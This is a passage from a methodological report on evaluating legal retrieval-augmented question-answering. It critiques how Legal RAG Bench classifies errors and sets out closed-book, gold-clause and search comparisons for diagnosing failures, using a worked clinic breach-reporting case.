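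Butler and Butler conclude that performance in legal question-answering depends mainly on search. Their design supports this for the five models they tested, but the size of an effect depends on which models are compared. Both language models were among the strongest of their time, while the search models ranged from 52% to 86%. Including a much weaker language model would probably have made the choice of language model look far more important.

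In this test, every combination answered more questions correctly than it found gold passages for, even though they also write that search sets the upper limit for many systems. With Text Embedding 3 Large, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave at least 25 correct answers without the gold passage. It may have used other relevant passages or its own knowledge. The published design has neither a closed-book run nor a run with the gold passages, which would help to separate these explanations.

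As in MLEB, the best-performing search model is sold by Butler and Butler's company, which is one reason for caution. Another is that the passages come from a manual explaining criminal law to judges in the Australian state of Victoria, and each question is meant to depend on a single passage. In a regulation, the answer may be spread over several clauses that refer to one another, and a search model that does well here could still handle those badly.

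### How much a better search can help

The benefit of a better search depends on how much the language model gains from the right passage. As a rough estimate:

gain in accuracy = gain in retrieval × gain from having the passage

Zheng and colleagues found that giving Llama 3 8B the gold passages raised its accuracy by at most 20 points. If a search found the right passage for another 10% of the questions, accuracy could therefore rise by only about 2 points. In *Legal RAG Bench*, switching from Text Embedding 3 Large to Kanon 2 raised retrieval by 34 points and correctness by 17.5. That is about two and a half times as much improvement per extra passage found as for Llama 3 8B, although the other passages retrieved may also have improved.

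For the strongest current models, search may matter less when they can run it themselves. In *NitiBench+*, a test on Thai law, the proprietary models scored at most 1.05 points lower on a ten-point scale when they searched than when they received the sections that the court had cited. Better search could therefore add little to their scores on that test, and the remaining difficulty is in applying the law to the facts. In RegOps-Bench, however, most of the loss came from the search. A result about which stage matters most applies to the rules, questions and models tested.

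What a model has memorized also affects the comparison. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) tested four models on Korean rules about which firms count as small or medium-sized, and found that no retrieval condition was better for all of them. The retrieved text added nothing for some models because they had already memorized those provisions.

### When a missed clause counts as a hallucination

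Butler and Butler sort errors with three questions, in this order:

1. Do the retrieved passages support the answer? If not, the error is a hallucination, even if the answer is right.
2. If they do and the answer is wrong, did the search find the gold passage? If not, it is a retrieval error.
3. If the search did find it, the error is one of reasoning.

They put hallucinations first because a user can't verify an unsupported answer. That makes sense for a warning to users, but it can mislead a developer who wants to know what to repair. Suppose the search for the clinic returns sections 2 and 4 but misses section 9:

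| Answer | Category under this order | What went wrong first |
|---|---|---|
| "Late. The limit was 72 hours." | Retrieval error | Search missed section 9 |
| "Late. The regulator never grants small clinics more time." | Hallucination | Search missed section 9 |
| "On time. Small clinics get 120 hours." | Hallucination | Search missed section 9, and the model guessed |

All three answers follow the same search failure, but one counts as a retrieval error and the other two as hallucinations. A developer who saw these counts might replace the language model instead of fixing the search.

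The results suggest that this happens in practice. Butler and Butler report a hallucination rate 6.75 points lower on average with Kanon 2 than with the other two search models, and they accept that poor search causes many hallucinations. Li and colleagues describe the same pattern in Legal-DC, where a model that lacks the relevant clause may still write a fluent answer from irrelevant ones. *GRACE* (2026) reports a more extreme case from Canadian law, in which a small model trained to answer with the statute provided gave unsupported citations 19.5% of the time with the statute and 83.2% without it.

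It is better to record whether each answer was supported, whether it was correct and whether the model found the relevant clauses, and to publish the combinations. If the model missed a clause, the tester can add it to the prompt and run the question again. If the answer is then correct and supported, the missing clause very likely caused the error, however the error was first labelled.

### Errors that remain when the search succeeds

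A tester can also split the results by whether the search found everything. *VELD-QA* (2026) did this with questions about long documents containing charts and other images. It compared each model's score when given the gold pages with its score when given the pages a search had found. GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models scored only 2 to 4 points lower with the search results when the search had found every gold page, but 35 to 39 points lower when it had missed one.

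Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 20 points even when every gold page was present, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 26. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. The other pages evidently interfered with its reading, so finding the gold pages more often would not have corrected most of its mistakes. The documents were not legal, but separating errors in finding text from errors in reading it works equally well for clauses.

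A tester can measure this interference directly by adding irrelevant passages. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, gave 14 models the same theoretical science questions under four conditions. The models averaged 55.9% with no documents, 75.4% with a list of the concepts they needed, and 62.9% with only the relevant documents. When related but useless documents were mixed in, the average fell to 51.2%, lower than with no documents.

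In principle, the drop from 75.4% to 62.9% measures how much worse a model does when it has to extract the concepts itself, and the further drop to 51.2% measures the effect of distractions. But Ying and colleagues also shortened long inputs by cutting out the middle. If they applied the cut to all the documents together, adding useless ones could have caused relevant text to be cut, so the second drop may overstate the effect of distractions.

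### Diagnosing the clinic case

The clinic's report was on time, so the gold answer is "complies". A tester can run the case closed-book, with the gold clauses (sections 2, 4 and 9), and with the search that people will actually use. The pattern of verdicts narrows down the cause:

| Closed-book | Gold clauses | Search | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates | Complies | Complies | The system found the clauses and applied them |
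| Violates | Complies | Violates | Search missed section 9, or other passages distracted the model |
| Violates | Violates | Violates | The model misread or misapplied the clauses, or the gold answer is wrong |
| Complies | Complies | Complies | The verdict may not depend on the rulebook at all |
| Violates | Violates | Complies | Luck, or the search found something useful that the gold set lacks |

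If the model answers "violates" in the closed-book condition, the answer probably comes from the GDPR's 72-hour deadline. If it answers "complies" in all three conditions, the tester should check its rule sensitivity.

When only the search condition fails, the tester should look at what the search returned. If section 9 is missing, adding it and running the case again will show whether its absence was enough to cause the error. If section 9 is already there, the tester can remove the other passages, because the model may have applied one of them instead, such as a strict 72-hour limit from another regulator's rulebook.

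If the model fails even when given the gold clauses, the tester might ask narrower questions, such as who gets 120 hours, how many staff the clinic has, and how many hours passed between Monday at 09:00 and Friday at 09:00. If the model answers "96 hours" and "eight staff" but applies section 9 only to holders with fewer than five staff, it has misread the clause. If it gets all three answers right and still answers "violates", the error is in combining them. The tester should ask these questions in separate conversations, because one could point the model to a detail it had missed.

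The gold answer also needs to be checked. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested a search system on questions about unemployment law in the US states, using answers compiled by the US Department of Labor. The system's accuracy was 83% at first. When the researchers checked its apparent false alarms against the statutes, they found that many were provisions the department had missed, and the accuracy rose to 92%.

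When there are many cases, the tester should compare the conditions question by question. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* reports that the search method got 11 more of the 300 Polish exam questions right than the closed-book run. There were 21 questions that only the search run got right and 10 that only the closed-book run got right. The net gain doesn't show the 10 that got worse, which are often the most useful to read.

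Suppose a tester runs 100 cases like the clinic's and counts the correct verdicts:

| Search result | Cases | Correct with gold clauses | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found every gold clause | 60 | 56 | 55 |
| Missed at least one | 40 | 34 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 70 |

The search condition has 20 fewer correct verdicts, and 19 of those come from cases where a clause was missing, so improving search should come first. Better search would do little for the ten cases that the model gets wrong even with the gold clauses. A lawyer should read those cases before anyone replaces the model.
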